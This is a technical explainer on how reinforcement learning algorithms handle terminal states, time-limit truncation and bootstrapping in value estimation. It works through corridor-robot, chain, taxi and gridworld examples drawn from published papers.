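# Terminal states and episode boundaries in reinforcement learning value estimation

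## What do an episode, a return and a value function mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The designers set the rewards so that a high total corresponds to the behaviour they want, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to raise that total. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the field as a class of methods for sequential decision-making. It differs from ordinary prediction because the decisions are sequential. A classifier trains on a fixed set of examples, but an agent's actions influence the data it will see later, as Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*. A good decision may also reduce the reward at first.

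Training usually proceeds in episodes. An episode is one run of interaction from a start to a reset, such as a game of chess or an attempt at a maze. During the episode, the algorithm estimates how much reward is still to come and uses those estimates to evaluate the agent's actions. When the episode stops, the algorithm needs a value for any reward after that point, which it will not observe.

### A robot in a corridor

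Suppose a two-legged robot starts partway along a corridor with a door at the far end. It walks until it falls or goes through the door.

The *state* describes the situation at one time step: the angle and speed of each joint, the tilt of the body, and the distance to the door. An *action* is a set of torques for the motors. In this example, the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it finishes upright, 0 for the step on which it falls, and 200 for the step that takes it through the door. The *policy*, written π, maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action, and the robot learns by changing this policy.

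A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the rule that determines the reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. A state containing only a robot's joint angles would violate this assumption, because a robot leaning ten degrees forward may be toppling or recovering, and we can't tell which without its velocities. Murphy treats the MDP as a simplification of the more general partially observable MDP, in which the agent's observations do not reveal the whole state of the environment.

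Researchers train on very similar machines in simulation. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page documents one in Gymnasium, an open-source library of standard training environments. The walker has seven body parts and six hinges. An action is six torques between −1 and 1, and an observation is 17 numbers, eight for positions and nine for velocities. At each step, the walker receives 1 if it counts as healthy, plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The environment has no door, and an episode terminates when the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 or its tilt exceeds 1 radian in either direction. By default, any episode still running stops after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time.

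### The return and the discount factor

An agent that cared only about its next reward would never give up anything now for something better later. What it should maximise is therefore the *return*, the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a power of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. If the robot stays up for four steps and falls on the fifth, its rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. With γ = 0.99 the return from the start is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 + 0.9703, or about 3.94.

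It is easier to compute this backwards, because each return contains the next one:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

No reward follows the fall, so the calculation starts from 0. The return from just before the step that causes the fall is also 0. Moving back one step at a time, the earlier returns are 1, then 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, then 2.97, then 3.94. Nearly every algorithm in the field relies on this recursion, which requires a starting value.

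Discounting keeps the sum finite when the rewards never stop. Take a constant reward r received forever. The return from now must equal r plus γ times the return from the next step, and since the future looks the same from every step, those two returns are equal. So G = r + γG, which gives

G = r / (1 − γ)

With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, standing upright forever has a value of 100. With γ = 0.9 the value is 10, and with γ = 0.999 it is 1,000, so a small change in γ can change the value tenfold. Earlier rewards also count for more. With γ = 0.99, the first hundred steps contribute about 63 of the 100.

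Even in a task that never ends, γ can be read as the probability that the process continues after each step. If rewards are not discounted but each step ends the process with probability 1 − γ, the chance of collecting the second reward is γ, the third γ², and so on, so the expected total exactly equals the discounted return. At γ = 0.99, this hypothetical process lasts 100 steps on average.

We can use the same arithmetic to compare plans. Nine upright steps followed by the door give a return of about 191, so the robot in the corridor gets a higher return by leaving than by standing still forever.

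### Value functions

The return belongs to one particular run, and luck affects it. The *value function* removes the luck by averaging. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there on:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Both Q(s,a) and the state value V(s) depend on the policy, so the same spot in the corridor has a higher value for a robot that walks well than for one that staggers.

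Suppose the robot stands one stride from the door, and a stride succeeds nine times in ten; otherwise the robot falls. If the policy is always to stride, Q(s, stride) = 0.9 × 200 = 180, and V(s) is also 180. Standing still for one step and striding afterwards gives Q(s, stand) = 1 + 0.99 × 180 = 179.2, so striding immediately is better by only 0.8. Many algorithms choose actions by comparing Q in this way, so a small error in a value can reverse the choice.

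Reward can also be high when value is low. A robot that has tripped but not yet hit the floor still receives its reward of 1 for the step, but the value of its state is close to zero. Bista's list of practical pitfalls begins with confusing reward with value.

### Two ways to learn a value

The robot has to estimate its value function from experience. The component that holds the estimate, a table or a neural network, is called the *critic*.

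*Monte Carlo* learning applies the definition of value directly. After the robot completes a walk, the algorithm computes the return that followed each state, and the critic's estimate for a state is the average of the returns seen after it. The advantage of this method is that it doesn't rely on other estimates. But each return depends on every random event between the state and the end of the walk, so the averages are noisy. The algorithm also can't learn from a walk until it ends, and in a task that never ends, it never has a complete return to learn from.

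*Temporal-difference* (TD) learning makes an update after one step. In place of the rewards it has not yet seen, it uses the critic's current estimate for the next state. That substitution is *bootstrapping*. The simplest version of the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next state and α, the step size, sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity r + γV(s′) is the *target*, and the whole bracket is the *TD error*.

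Suppose the critic estimates the value of the robot's current state at 40. The robot takes a step, stays upright, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a steadier posture with an estimated value of 60. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4, and the TD error is 60.4 − 40 = 20.4. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the earlier state rises by 2.04 to 42.04, before the robot has finished its walk. Q-learning, a widely used TD method, applies the same idea to actions. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* tutorial gives its target as r + γ times the largest Q-value in the next state.

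TD learning updates one estimate from another, which often works better than waiting for the actual return, as Monte Carlo learning does. An example with different rewards shows why. Reaching the door now gives a reward of 1, nothing else gives a reward, and there is no discounting. The robot makes ten walks. Nine start at point B, near the door, and eight of those reach it. The tenth starts further back at A, passes through B, and ends in a fall. The robot has reached the door in eight of its ten walks through B, so both methods give V(B) = 0.8. For A, Monte Carlo learning has only one return to average, which is 0, so it gives V(A) = 0. TD learning, run repeatedly over the same ten walks, settles on V(A) = 0.8, because the only walk from A led to B, and B is worth 0.8.

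If the Markov assumption holds, 0.8 is the better prediction for the next walk from A, because it uses all ten walks rather than one. If the assumption fails, for example because the longer walk drains a battery whose charge the state omits, then estimating A's value from B's is misleading, and the Monte Carlo estimate may be more accurate.

The same linkage has a drawback. Each estimate depends on the next, so an error in the value used at the end of an episode affects the estimates for earlier steps. On a fixed path with a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 100 at the end becomes an error of 99 one step earlier and about 37 a hundred steps earlier.

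### Tasks of different lengths

In a post on Gymnasium's interface design, the Farama Foundation divides tasks by whether and when they stop.

A *finite-horizon* task lasts a fixed number of steps. The corridor robot would have one if it had to cover as much ground as possible in exactly 1,000 steps. Its state would then have to include the time remaining, because a robot with two steps left can cover far less ground than one with 900. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the return here is a finite sum, so γ can equal 1, although practitioners commonly keep it lower to favour early rewards.

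An *indefinite-horizon* task must end but can take any number of steps. For example, a robot might walk along a corridor until it reaches the door or falls. This task is indefinite-horizon if the robot cannot stay in the corridor forever.

A *continuing* task has no end. If the robot patrols the corridor and can get up after a fall, it can still earn rewards after any state. Discounting keeps the return finite, since the plain sum of a steady reward would be infinite. An experimenter still cannot run the patrol forever, and will want to restart the robot from varied positions so that it visits more of the corridor. The learning algorithm therefore receives data from continuing tasks in episodes too.

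### Termination and truncation

On Monday, the original robot falls at step 340. Under the rules of the MDP, which define the task, a robot on the floor can earn no further reward. The fall is therefore a *termination*, and the fallen state is a *terminal state*. Going through the door is also a termination, so the word covers both success and failure.

A robot is walking steadily at step 1,000 when the experimenter picks it up and puts it back at the start. This is *truncation*, a stop imposed from outside the task. Without it, the robot would have taken step 1,001 and collected another reward.

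The sources distinguish termination from truncation slightly differently. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper that presents the library, bases termination on the state the agent has reached and truncation on elapsed time. The Farama Foundation's post separates the two by whether the stopping condition lies inside or outside the MDP. These definitions usually agree, but they differ when a robot leaves the laboratory's test area. That event depends on the robot's state, which would make it termination by the paper's wording, but the post counts it as truncation because the edge is a physical restriction of the laboratory and not part of the task. Conversely, a limit of 1,000 steps that is part of the task would be truncation by the paper's wording, but the post counts it as termination.

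The inside-or-outside test is more useful for estimating values because it tracks whether the task would have offered more reward, which is what a value function measures. In an example from Towers and colleagues, a racing car has to complete a set number of laps, and the label given to the finish can change how the agent learns to drive. If the finish is a termination, the best policy may cross the line at a speed that would cause a crash moments later, because nothing after the finish affects the agent's return. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, and gives up some time on the last lap to keep control of the car.

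Suppose the earlier transition, with a current estimate of 40, a reward of 1 and a next state worth 60, is the corridor robot's thousandth step, when the time limit triggers a reset. If the algorithm treats the reset as the end of the task, the target is 1 and the critic's estimate drops to 36.1. If it continues to bootstrap, as Pardo and colleagues recommend when the limit is only a training device, the target is 60.4 and the estimate rises to 42.04. The robot did the same thing in both cases, and the updates differ only in the value the algorithm assigns to the future after the reset.

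## Why is the value after a terminal state set to zero?

When the corridor robot falls, the TD target for its last step includes the value of the fallen state, which the standard algorithms set to zero. This value follows from the definition of the return. To derive it, we can describe the end of an episode as a state that the agent enters and never leaves.

### The end as an absorbing state

So far the return has been a finite sum in tasks that end and an infinite sum in tasks that continue. We can use the infinite sum for both if we treat the robot's fall as a move into an *absorbing state*, where every action leads back to the same state and every reward is zero. A robot that stays up for four steps and falls on the fifth then receives rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and so on forever. With γ = 0.99, the return is still 3.94 because the added rewards are all zero.

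The value of the absorbing state follows from the same recursion as any other value. It equals a reward of zero plus γ times itself:

V = 0 + γV, so (1 − γ)V = 0

The end of an episode can be modeled as an extra state that always leads back to itself with zero reward, so its value satisfies V = γV. If γ is below 1, the only solution is V = 0. If γ equals 1, any number satisfies the equation, and the zero comes instead from the definition of value as the expected sum of future rewards, all of which are zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same result without the extra state, arguing that planning and learning algorithms have to give a terminal state a value of zero because the agent takes no actions and collects no rewards there.

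The value after a terminal state, such as a fall, is set to zero because the designers have decided that no later rewards count. The zero is therefore part of the objective, and no data are missing. If an episode is truncated instead, later rewards still count, and the algorithm has to estimate them.

The fallen state and the state beyond the door both have a value of zero, even though one is a failure and the other a success. The difference is in the reward for the step that leads there, which is 0 for the fall and 200 for the door. Designers who think a fall has lasting consequences can include them in that reward. Suppose they want a fallen robot to lose 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, that loss has a value of −100 from the fallen state, or −99 when discounted back to the step that causes the fall. A reward of −99 for that step, followed by zeros, therefore gives the same return.

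### The terminal mask

In code, the zero usually takes the form of a factor in the TD target. Let d be 1 if the step led to a terminal state and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − d) is the *terminal mask*, and the target for a state value becomes

r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

Two TD methods are common for action values. *Sarsa*, named for the state, action, reward, state and action in each update, uses the action the agent takes next, a′. Q-learning uses the best available action instead.

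Sarsa: r + γ(1 − d)Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ(1 − d) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

After a fall there is no next action, so a′ and the maximum over actions have no meaning. A program still has to put some number in place of the maximum, and the mask multiplies that number by zero. For the robot one stride from the door, the target is then only the last reward, 200 or 0, and the average is the 180 worked out earlier.

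### A chain of three states

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) uses a task small enough to solve by hand, with three states in a row, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The agent can move left or right, and the episode ends when it moves right from s₃. Every step has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. We can evaluate a policy that always moves right, starting with all estimates at zero. Each sweep replaces every estimate with its one-step target, computed from the previous sweep's estimates.

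| Sweep | V(s₁) | V(s₂) | V(s₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The value of s₃ is correct after one sweep, because its target is −1 + 0 and contains no estimate. The second sweep uses that value to correct s₂, and the third uses the value of s₂ to correct s₁. The fourth sweep changes nothing. Each value is now minus the number of steps to the end, and all three depend on the zero that follows s₃. A smaller step size would lead to the same values more slowly.

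An *n-step target* includes several actual rewards before it bootstraps:

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

If the episode terminates within those n steps, the sum stops at the last reward and the final term drops out. With two-step targets in the chain, the target for s₃ is −1, since only one reward remains. The target for s₂ is −1 − 1 = −2, and the target for s₁ is −2 + V(s₃). The first sweep therefore gives −2, −2, −1 for s₁, s₂ and s₃, and the second gives the correct −3, −2, −1. With three-step targets, one sweep is enough because every target extends to the end of the episode.

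Monte Carlo learning also assumes that the value after a terminal state is zero, even though it never bootstraps. Grześ writes the return of a finite episode as a sum that stops at the last state in which the agent acts, which gives the same total as adding zeros for everything afterward. Averaging actual returns therefore cannot show whether the value after a terminal state, such as a fall, should be zero, because the returns are already calculated with that value set to zero.

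### What goes wrong without the mask

If a programmer forgets the mask, every target includes γV(s′), even when s′ is terminal. In a small table, this mistake may do no harm. If the table starts at zero, the terminal state's entry stays at zero, because TD learning updates a state's entry only when the agent takes a step from that state, and the agent never takes a step from a terminal state. The targets are then correct, but only because of how the table was initialized.

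If a program reads the terminal state's value from the table, the learned values are correct only when that entry starts at zero. Programmers sometimes start a table with high values to encourage the agent to try new actions. If every entry in the chain starts at 10, the terminal entry stays at 10, and the other values settle at 7, 8 and 9 instead of −3, −2 and −1.

In the undiscounted chain this error is the same for every state, so moving right still looks best. It can change behaviour when an episode can end in more than one place. Grześ demonstrates the effect with *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards to guide learning. A common form adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where the potential Φ(s) is the designer's rough score for a state. Over an episode of N steps the intermediate potentials cancel, and the shaped return equals the original return plus

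γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions affect where the episode ends but not the potential of the starting state. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) therefore matters to the agent's choice, because it adds as much to the return as a terminal value of Φ(s_N) would. In Grześ's example, one exit has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ, and chooses the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode terminates fixes this, and is the same convention as setting the value after a terminal state to zero.

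A neural critic is more vulnerable to a missing terminal mask than a table is. It has no separate entry for the terminal state, so it computes that state's value from weights learned on other states. A robot that has just fallen may look much like one in a stumble from which it usually recovers. If the critic values such stumbles at 40 and gives the fallen state the same value, then with zero reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the fall is 39.6 when it should be 0.

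The error can also compound. Suppose a robot is certain to go through the door on its next step, so the correct value of its state is 200. If the critic always gives the terminal state half the value of the state before it, the estimate settles where V = 200 + 0.99 × 0.5V, at about 396. If the critic always gives both states the same value, V = 200 + 0.99V and the estimate climbs towards 20,000, the value of going through the door on every step forever.

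Automatic resets produce a different error. If the software restarts the environment as soon as an episode ends, the next observation in the data may be the first state of the next episode. Without a mask, the target for a fall then includes the value of that starting state. For a robot whose starting state has a value of 191, falling appears to be worth 0.99 × 191, or about 189.

In the three-state chain, if the reset is not masked, the target for s₃ includes the value of s₁. Without discounting, every estimate then falls by 1 in each sweep indefinitely. With γ = 0.9, all three estimates converge to −10 instead of the correct values of −2.71, −1.9 and −1 for s₁, s₂ and s₃, so they no longer show that s₃ is closer to the end than s₁.

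Those values would be correct for a different task, in which the agent returns to the start every time it reaches the end of the chain. A designer might want that for a robot that should keep working after a fall. The missing mask is a mistake because it makes the algorithm estimate values for an endless task when the stated task ends.

### Zero as an anchor

The inflated values of 7, 8 and 9 have the same differences between neighbouring states as the correct ones. Without discounting, the equations for the chain are

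V(s₁) = −1 + V(s₂)

V(s₂) = −1 + V(s₃)

V(s₃) = −1 + V(end)

Only the last equation determines the overall level of the values, and it can do so only if V(end) is known. Setting V(end) to zero provides that value.

When γ is below 1, the rewards also help to fix the scale of the values. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) prove in *Relative Value Learning* that if a constant c is added to every value and (1 − γ)c to every reward, the values still satisfy the Bellman equations and the agent's preferences between actions do not change. For this to hold after an episode ends, the absorbing state would have to give a reward of (1 − γ)c on every step forever. By convention its reward is always zero, so adding a constant only to the rewards before the end can change which behaviour is best.

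Because choices between actions depend only on differences, Höftmann and colleagues train a critic that never estimates the value of a single state. Its input is a pair of states, and its output Δ(sᵢ, sⱼ) estimates V(sᵢ) − V(sⱼ). To update it, the algorithm takes one step from each state and uses the target

(rᵢ − rⱼ) + γ × (the difference between the two next states)

If neither episode ends, the critic can supply that difference. If one of them does, the difference is the ordinary value of the surviving state minus zero, and this critic has no ordinary values. The method therefore distinguishes four cases:

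| Which next states are terminal | Term for the difference |
|---|---|
| Neither | Δ(s′ᵢ, s′ⱼ) |
| Only s′ⱼ | Δ(s′ᵢ, sⱼ) + rⱼ |
| Only s′ᵢ | Δ(sᵢ, s′ⱼ) − rᵢ |
| Both | 0 |

If only s′ⱼ is terminal, the algorithm needs V(s′ᵢ), which equals Δ(s′ᵢ, sⱼ) + V(sⱼ). The episode ended right after sⱼ, so the return from sⱼ was just rⱼ, which replaces V(sⱼ). When both next states are terminal, a similar derivation gives Δ(sᵢ, sⱼ) + rⱼ − rᵢ, but Höftmann and colleagues use 0 by default because both terminal values are zero and the simpler term is less noisy. For n-step targets, they stop both sums where the earlier of the two episodes ends, then apply the same cases.

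We can check the formula using the corridor. Let sⱼ be the position one stride from the door, worth 180, and let s′ᵢ be a state worth 60. The correct difference between s′ᵢ and a terminal state is 60 − 0 = 60. The formula gives (60 − 180) + 200 = 80 if the stride succeeds and (60 − 180) + 0 = −120 if it fails. The stride succeeds nine times in ten, so the average is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−120) = 60, which matches the correct difference.

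That example works because the stride ends the episode either way. If an episode only sometimes ends after sⱼ, the substitution is biased. For example, a robot in mid-corridor might be in a state with a value of 100 and have a fatal fall once in a hundred steps. When it falls, the formula replaces the 100 with a reward of 0, so the target is 100 too low. The other ninety-nine steps use the ordinary term, which does not compensate, so the average target is about 1 too low. Höftmann and colleagues mark the substitution as an approximation.

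PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy with the help of a critic, scored higher with this method than with an ordinary critic on 30 of the 49 Atari games tested. At least in these games, a critic can therefore go without absolute values for most of its training, but its targets still depend on setting the value after a terminal state to zero.

### Termination as a discount

An absorbing state makes the return easy to define but describes training poorly, because an agent that stays in it forever can't begin another episode. In practice, as White puts it, the agent is "teleported" to a start state. White proposes describing the data as they actually arrive, with an ordinary transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next, and letting the discount factor depend on the transition. It becomes a function γ(s, a, s′). Writing γₜ₊₁ for the discount on the step from time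 t to t + 1, the return is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₁Rₜ₊₂ + γₜ₊₁γₜ₊₂Rₜ₊₃ + …

In the chain, moving right from s₃ takes the agent back to s₁. That transition has a discount of 0, and every other transition has a discount of 1. Any reward from the next episode is multiplied by a product of discounts that includes the 0, so it contributes nothing, and the values are again −3, −2 and −1.

Setting the discount to 0 at termination gives the same one-step target as the mask, since γ(1 − d) is also 0 there, but it also simplifies methods that use an *eligibility trace*. This is a fading record of recently visited states that lets one TD error update many of them. The trace must be empty when a new episode starts, or errors from the new episode will change the values of states visited in the old one. Programmers usually write a separate step to clear it, which White describes as error-prone. Each step multiplies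 the trace by the discount, so a discount of 0 clears it automatically.

The discount has to belong to the transition, not to a state. Suppose the 0 is attached to arriving in s₁. Moving right from s₃ then gets its correct value of −1, but moving left from s₂ also gets −1, because that step also arrives in s₁. Its correct value under the always-right policy is −4. An agent at s₂ would turn back, because −1 is better than the −2 it would get for going on. Attaching the 0 to s₃ also fails, since it cuts off the return one step early and doesn't mark the actual end of the episode.

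White found this behaviour in a simulated taxi that had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Most steps gave a reward of -1, and turns gave slightly less. When the 0 was attached to the state of being at the pick-up point with the passenger aboard, the taxi collected the passenger, then repeatedly drove one square away and came back. Each time it came back, the remaining negative rewards were cut off, so this loop looked better than completing the trip.

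A designer can avoid this by adding extra states that mark each transition, but White calculates that a task with n states and |A| actions may then need |A|n² + n states, which is 21 for the three-state chain. The critic will also learn a separate value for an added end state unless the designer gives it the same description as the start state or an all-zero one. White argues that this wastes some of the critic's capacity and may make other values less accurate, but does not measure the effect.

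The discount can also lie between 0 and 1. When White gave the taxi's pick-up transition a discount of 0, the taxi took the route to the passenger with the fewest turns, then had to make more turns on the way to the destination, for a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1, the taxi took some account of the second half of the trip, approached the passenger from a better direction and scored −7.7. The values were correct for the discount in both cases, but a discount of 0 at the pick-up defines a task in which the rest of the journey doesn't matter, and the designer cared about the whole trip.

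### When γ can equal 1

The chain has no discounting, so its values are finite only because the agent reaches the end. A policy that always moves left never gets there, so its return is minus infinity. With a reward of +1 per step, the same policy would have an infinite return, and comparing two such policies would be meaningless.

Grześ therefore allows γ = 1 in two cases. In the first, the number of steps is limited, as in the finite-horizon tasks described earlier, where the value with no steps left is zero. In the second, the agent can reach, from every state, an absorbing goal with reward zero, and all other states have negative rewards. The negative rewards are needed because the agent might never go to the goal, even if it is reachable. They give any policy that avoids the goal forever the worst possible return.

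Rewards of zero before the end cause a subtler problem. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for going through the door and 0 for every other step. With γ = 1, standing still for a step and then walking to the door is worth as much as walking there now. This remains true however long the robot has waited, so a robot that breaks ties in favour of standing still will never leave, even though its estimates are all correct. With γ = 0.99, each step of waiting reduces the value by 1 per cent, so walking to the door immediately is worth more.

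In White's formulation, repeated updates converge to one set of values for a fixed policy if the policy sometimes takes a transition whose discount is below 1. This holds for tasks with finitely many states where the policy settles into a single long-run pattern of visits. The always-right policy in the chain meets the discount condition because its last step has a discount of 0, even though every other step has a discount of 1.

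## Should an episode cut off by a time limit count as ended?

The purpose of a time limit determines whether to count the rewards a robot could have earned after it. Pardo and colleagues distinguish two cases.

If the time limit is part of the task, as in the finite-horizon tasks described earlier, the value at the limit is zero and the state must include the time remaining. An agent that receives the time remaining is called *time-aware*.

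If the limit only serves training, the algorithm must bootstrap from the last state before the reset, which Pardo and colleagues call *partial-episode bootstrapping*. The TD targets in the two cases are:

| What happened on the step | Limit belongs to the task | Limit only serves training |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fell or went through the door | r | r |
| The time limit stopped the episode | r | r + γV(s′) |
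| The episode went on | r + γV(s′, time left) | r + γV(s′) |

To apply the right row, the algorithm needs a record from the training software of why each episode stopped.

### How far the error reaches

With γ = 0.99, standing upright forever for a reward of 1 per step is worth 100, as worked out earlier. Suppose a training limit stops the robot 50 steps from now. The rewards it collects before the cut-off add up to

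(1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 39.5

If the algorithm counts the cut-off as an end, it values the state at 39.5. Bootstrapping adds the missing 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or about 60.5, for a total of 100.

The error shrinks by 1 per cent with each step back from the time limit, so it takes 459 steps to fall below 1. The error is above 1 for nearly half of every episode with a limit of 1,000 steps, and for the whole episode with a limit of 300.

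If the time limit were part of the task, the correct value would be 39.5 rather than 100. The data do not show whether it is.

### Learning without a clock

In a task that really ends after 50 steps, the standing robot's state is worth 39.5 at the start and 1 just before the last step. A critic can learn both values only if its inputs include the time remaining. Pardo and colleagues picture such a task as a stack of copies of the same MDP, one for each time step. Every action moves the agent to the next copy, and the last copy leads to a terminal state. When the limit is always the same, the number of steps taken works equally well, and the agent can count them itself.

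Without a clock, the copies look identical. This is *state aliasing*, in which states that differ in value give the critic the same input. The critic must then settle on one number for all fifty steps. In TD learning, one update in fifty has a target of 1 and the others bootstrap, so the estimate settles where

V = 1 + 0.99 × (49/50) × V

which gives about 33.6. That is far below the 100 of a task that continues. It is also too high for the task that ends, where the average return over the fifty steps is only 21.8. A critic that treats the limit as an end but cannot see it coming is wrong for both objectives.

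The size of the distortion also depends on the agent's policy, because the apparent chance that a visit to a given state ends the episode changes with the policy even when the environment stays the same. If an agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, one in T of its visits to that state ends the episode, whereas an agent that always leaves at once never sees an episode end there.

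Sometimes a policy needs to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues devised the Last Moment problem, in which the agent starts in state A and can either stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. The agent cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The episode stops after a fixed number of steps, and this limit is part of the task.

Without discounting, a jump on the last step earns 1, a jump one step earlier earns 1 − 1 = 0, and a jump two steps earlier earns −1. The best plan is to wait in A and jump on the last step, which a time-aware agent can learn. An agent without a clock sees the same state A at every step, so it cannot choose differently on the last one. Pardo and colleagues say the best it can do is stay in A, which is true for limits of three steps or more. With a limit of two, deciding whether to jump by a coin toss at each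 step would earn 0.25 on average.

If the algorithm wrongly bootstrapped at this limit, it would value the trap at −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Jumping would then seem worth 1 − 99 = −98 at every step, so the agent would never jump.

An agent with a clock can also adjust how much risk it takes. In another of their tasks, a car waits in a slow queue and earns a reward of 1 for reaching an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 per cent of the time but causes a crash 10 per cent of the time.

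With one place to go and one step left, overtaking is better than waiting because it succeeds with probability 0.8 rather than 0.5. With two steps left, waiting first is better. Waiting and then overtaking if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while overtaking straight away, and again if the car has neither moved nor crashed, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. PPO with a clock learned to change its action with the time left, while PPO without one learned various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking, depending on the random seed.

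### The Two-Goal Gridworld

State aliasing can cause problems even when an agent can act optimally without knowing how much time is left. In the Two-Goal Gridworld, one corner of a grid gives a reward of 50 and the opposite corner gives 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, staying in place gives 0, and an episode stops after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal. The agent starts in a random cell and learns by Q-learning with γ = 0.99.

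From a cell next to the larger goal, one move earns 50 − 1 = 49, and the episode ends there whatever the clock shows. From cells further away, the agent may have one, two or three steps left. Pardo and colleagues treat these as equally common. A third of the updates then come from the last step and contain only the cost of the move, while the other two thirds bootstrap from the best neighbouring cell:

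v(s) = ⅔ × (−1 + 0.99 × v(best neighbour)) + ⅓ × (−1)

This simplifies to −1 + 0.66 × v(best neighbour). Starting from 49, the values are 31.3, 19.7 and 12.0 for cells two, three and four steps away. The table compares them with the correct values for an agent with three steps left and with the values for a task without a time limit.

| Steps to the larger goal | Learned without a clock | Correct with three steps left | Correct with no time limit |
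|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 44.6 |

An agent four steps from the goal cannot reach it in three, so it should stay where it is for a value of 0. Because the learned value is 12.0, the agent instead moves towards the goal and loses 1 unit of reward per move without arriving.

The false value builds up through a chain of updates. An agent that starts four steps away moves one cell closer, where it has two steps left. Its target includes the value of that cell, which partly reflects other episodes that began there with three steps left and did reach the goal. Each update uses real experience, but no single episode could follow the whole chain. Monte Carlo learning avoids this error because it uses complete returns, but it still can't solve the Last Moment problem without a clock.

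A policy based on position alone would be good enough here, since every episode starts with three steps remaining. The agent could head for a goal from any cell within three steps of one and stay put everywhere else. Leaving the remaining time out of the agent's input causes problems during training, because updates for the same cell with different amounts of time left are mixed together.

The same learned values are also wrong if the three-step limit is used only for training. Suppose the goals are five steps apart and the agent stands next to the smaller one. Entering it earns 20 − 1 = 19. The larger goal is four steps away, and the agent values that route at only 12.0, so it takes the smaller reward. With bootstrapping at the limit, the agent values the longer route at 44.6 and takes it. In the experiment, the agent that treated the limit as an end always went for the closest goal, and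 the agent that bootstrapped learned to go for the more rewarding one.

### Experiments with simulated robots

For their larger experiments, Pardo and colleagues used OpenAI's 2017 implementation of PPO on 19 control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They ran it with and without the remaining time as one extra input, using the same ten random seeds for each version. The time limit was 1,000 steps in every task except one, where it was 50.

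With γ = 0.99, the two versions often improved at the same rate at first, and then the version without a clock levelled off, for example in the walker and humanoid tasks. A robot that falls early never reaches the time limit. Once it walks well, many of its episodes stop at the limit, and the critic then receives inconsistent targets for similar states.

With γ = 1, PPO often collapsed when it did not receive the time as an input. At this discount factor, a steady reward of 1 produces returns from 1 to 1,000 for states that look identical, whereas with γ = 0.99 the returns stay below 100. In a pole-balancing task, the critic that received the time learned a value that falls towards zero as the limit approaches, while the critic without it learned a constant value.

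The best-known result comes from the hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The leap gains some extra distance, and the fall loses no reward because the episode is ending anyway. Although this policy works well for a 300-step task, it is unsuitable for a robot that should keep hopping.

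They then trained the hopper and the walker to keep moving indefinitely. Training episodes stopped after 300 steps, and test episodes could run for up to a million. PPO that bootstrapped at the time limit did much better than standard PPO. One hopper trained on 200-step episodes kept going for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

That hopper is better evidence of endurance than the scores are, because the scores are discounted returns. With γ = 0.99, rewards after the first few hundred steps add almost nothing, so a robot that falls at step 1,000 scores nearly as well as one that never falls.

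A task with no terminal state shows the benefit of bootstrapping at the time limit more directly. A ball pushes a cube to a target, which moves elsewhere each time the cube arrives. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, enough to reach about one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at the limit reached far more targets than the one that did not.

These comparisons are learning curves, with no overall percentage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says Pardo and colleagues found a loss of 20–40 per cent on standard MuJoCo tasks, but their paper contains no such figure.

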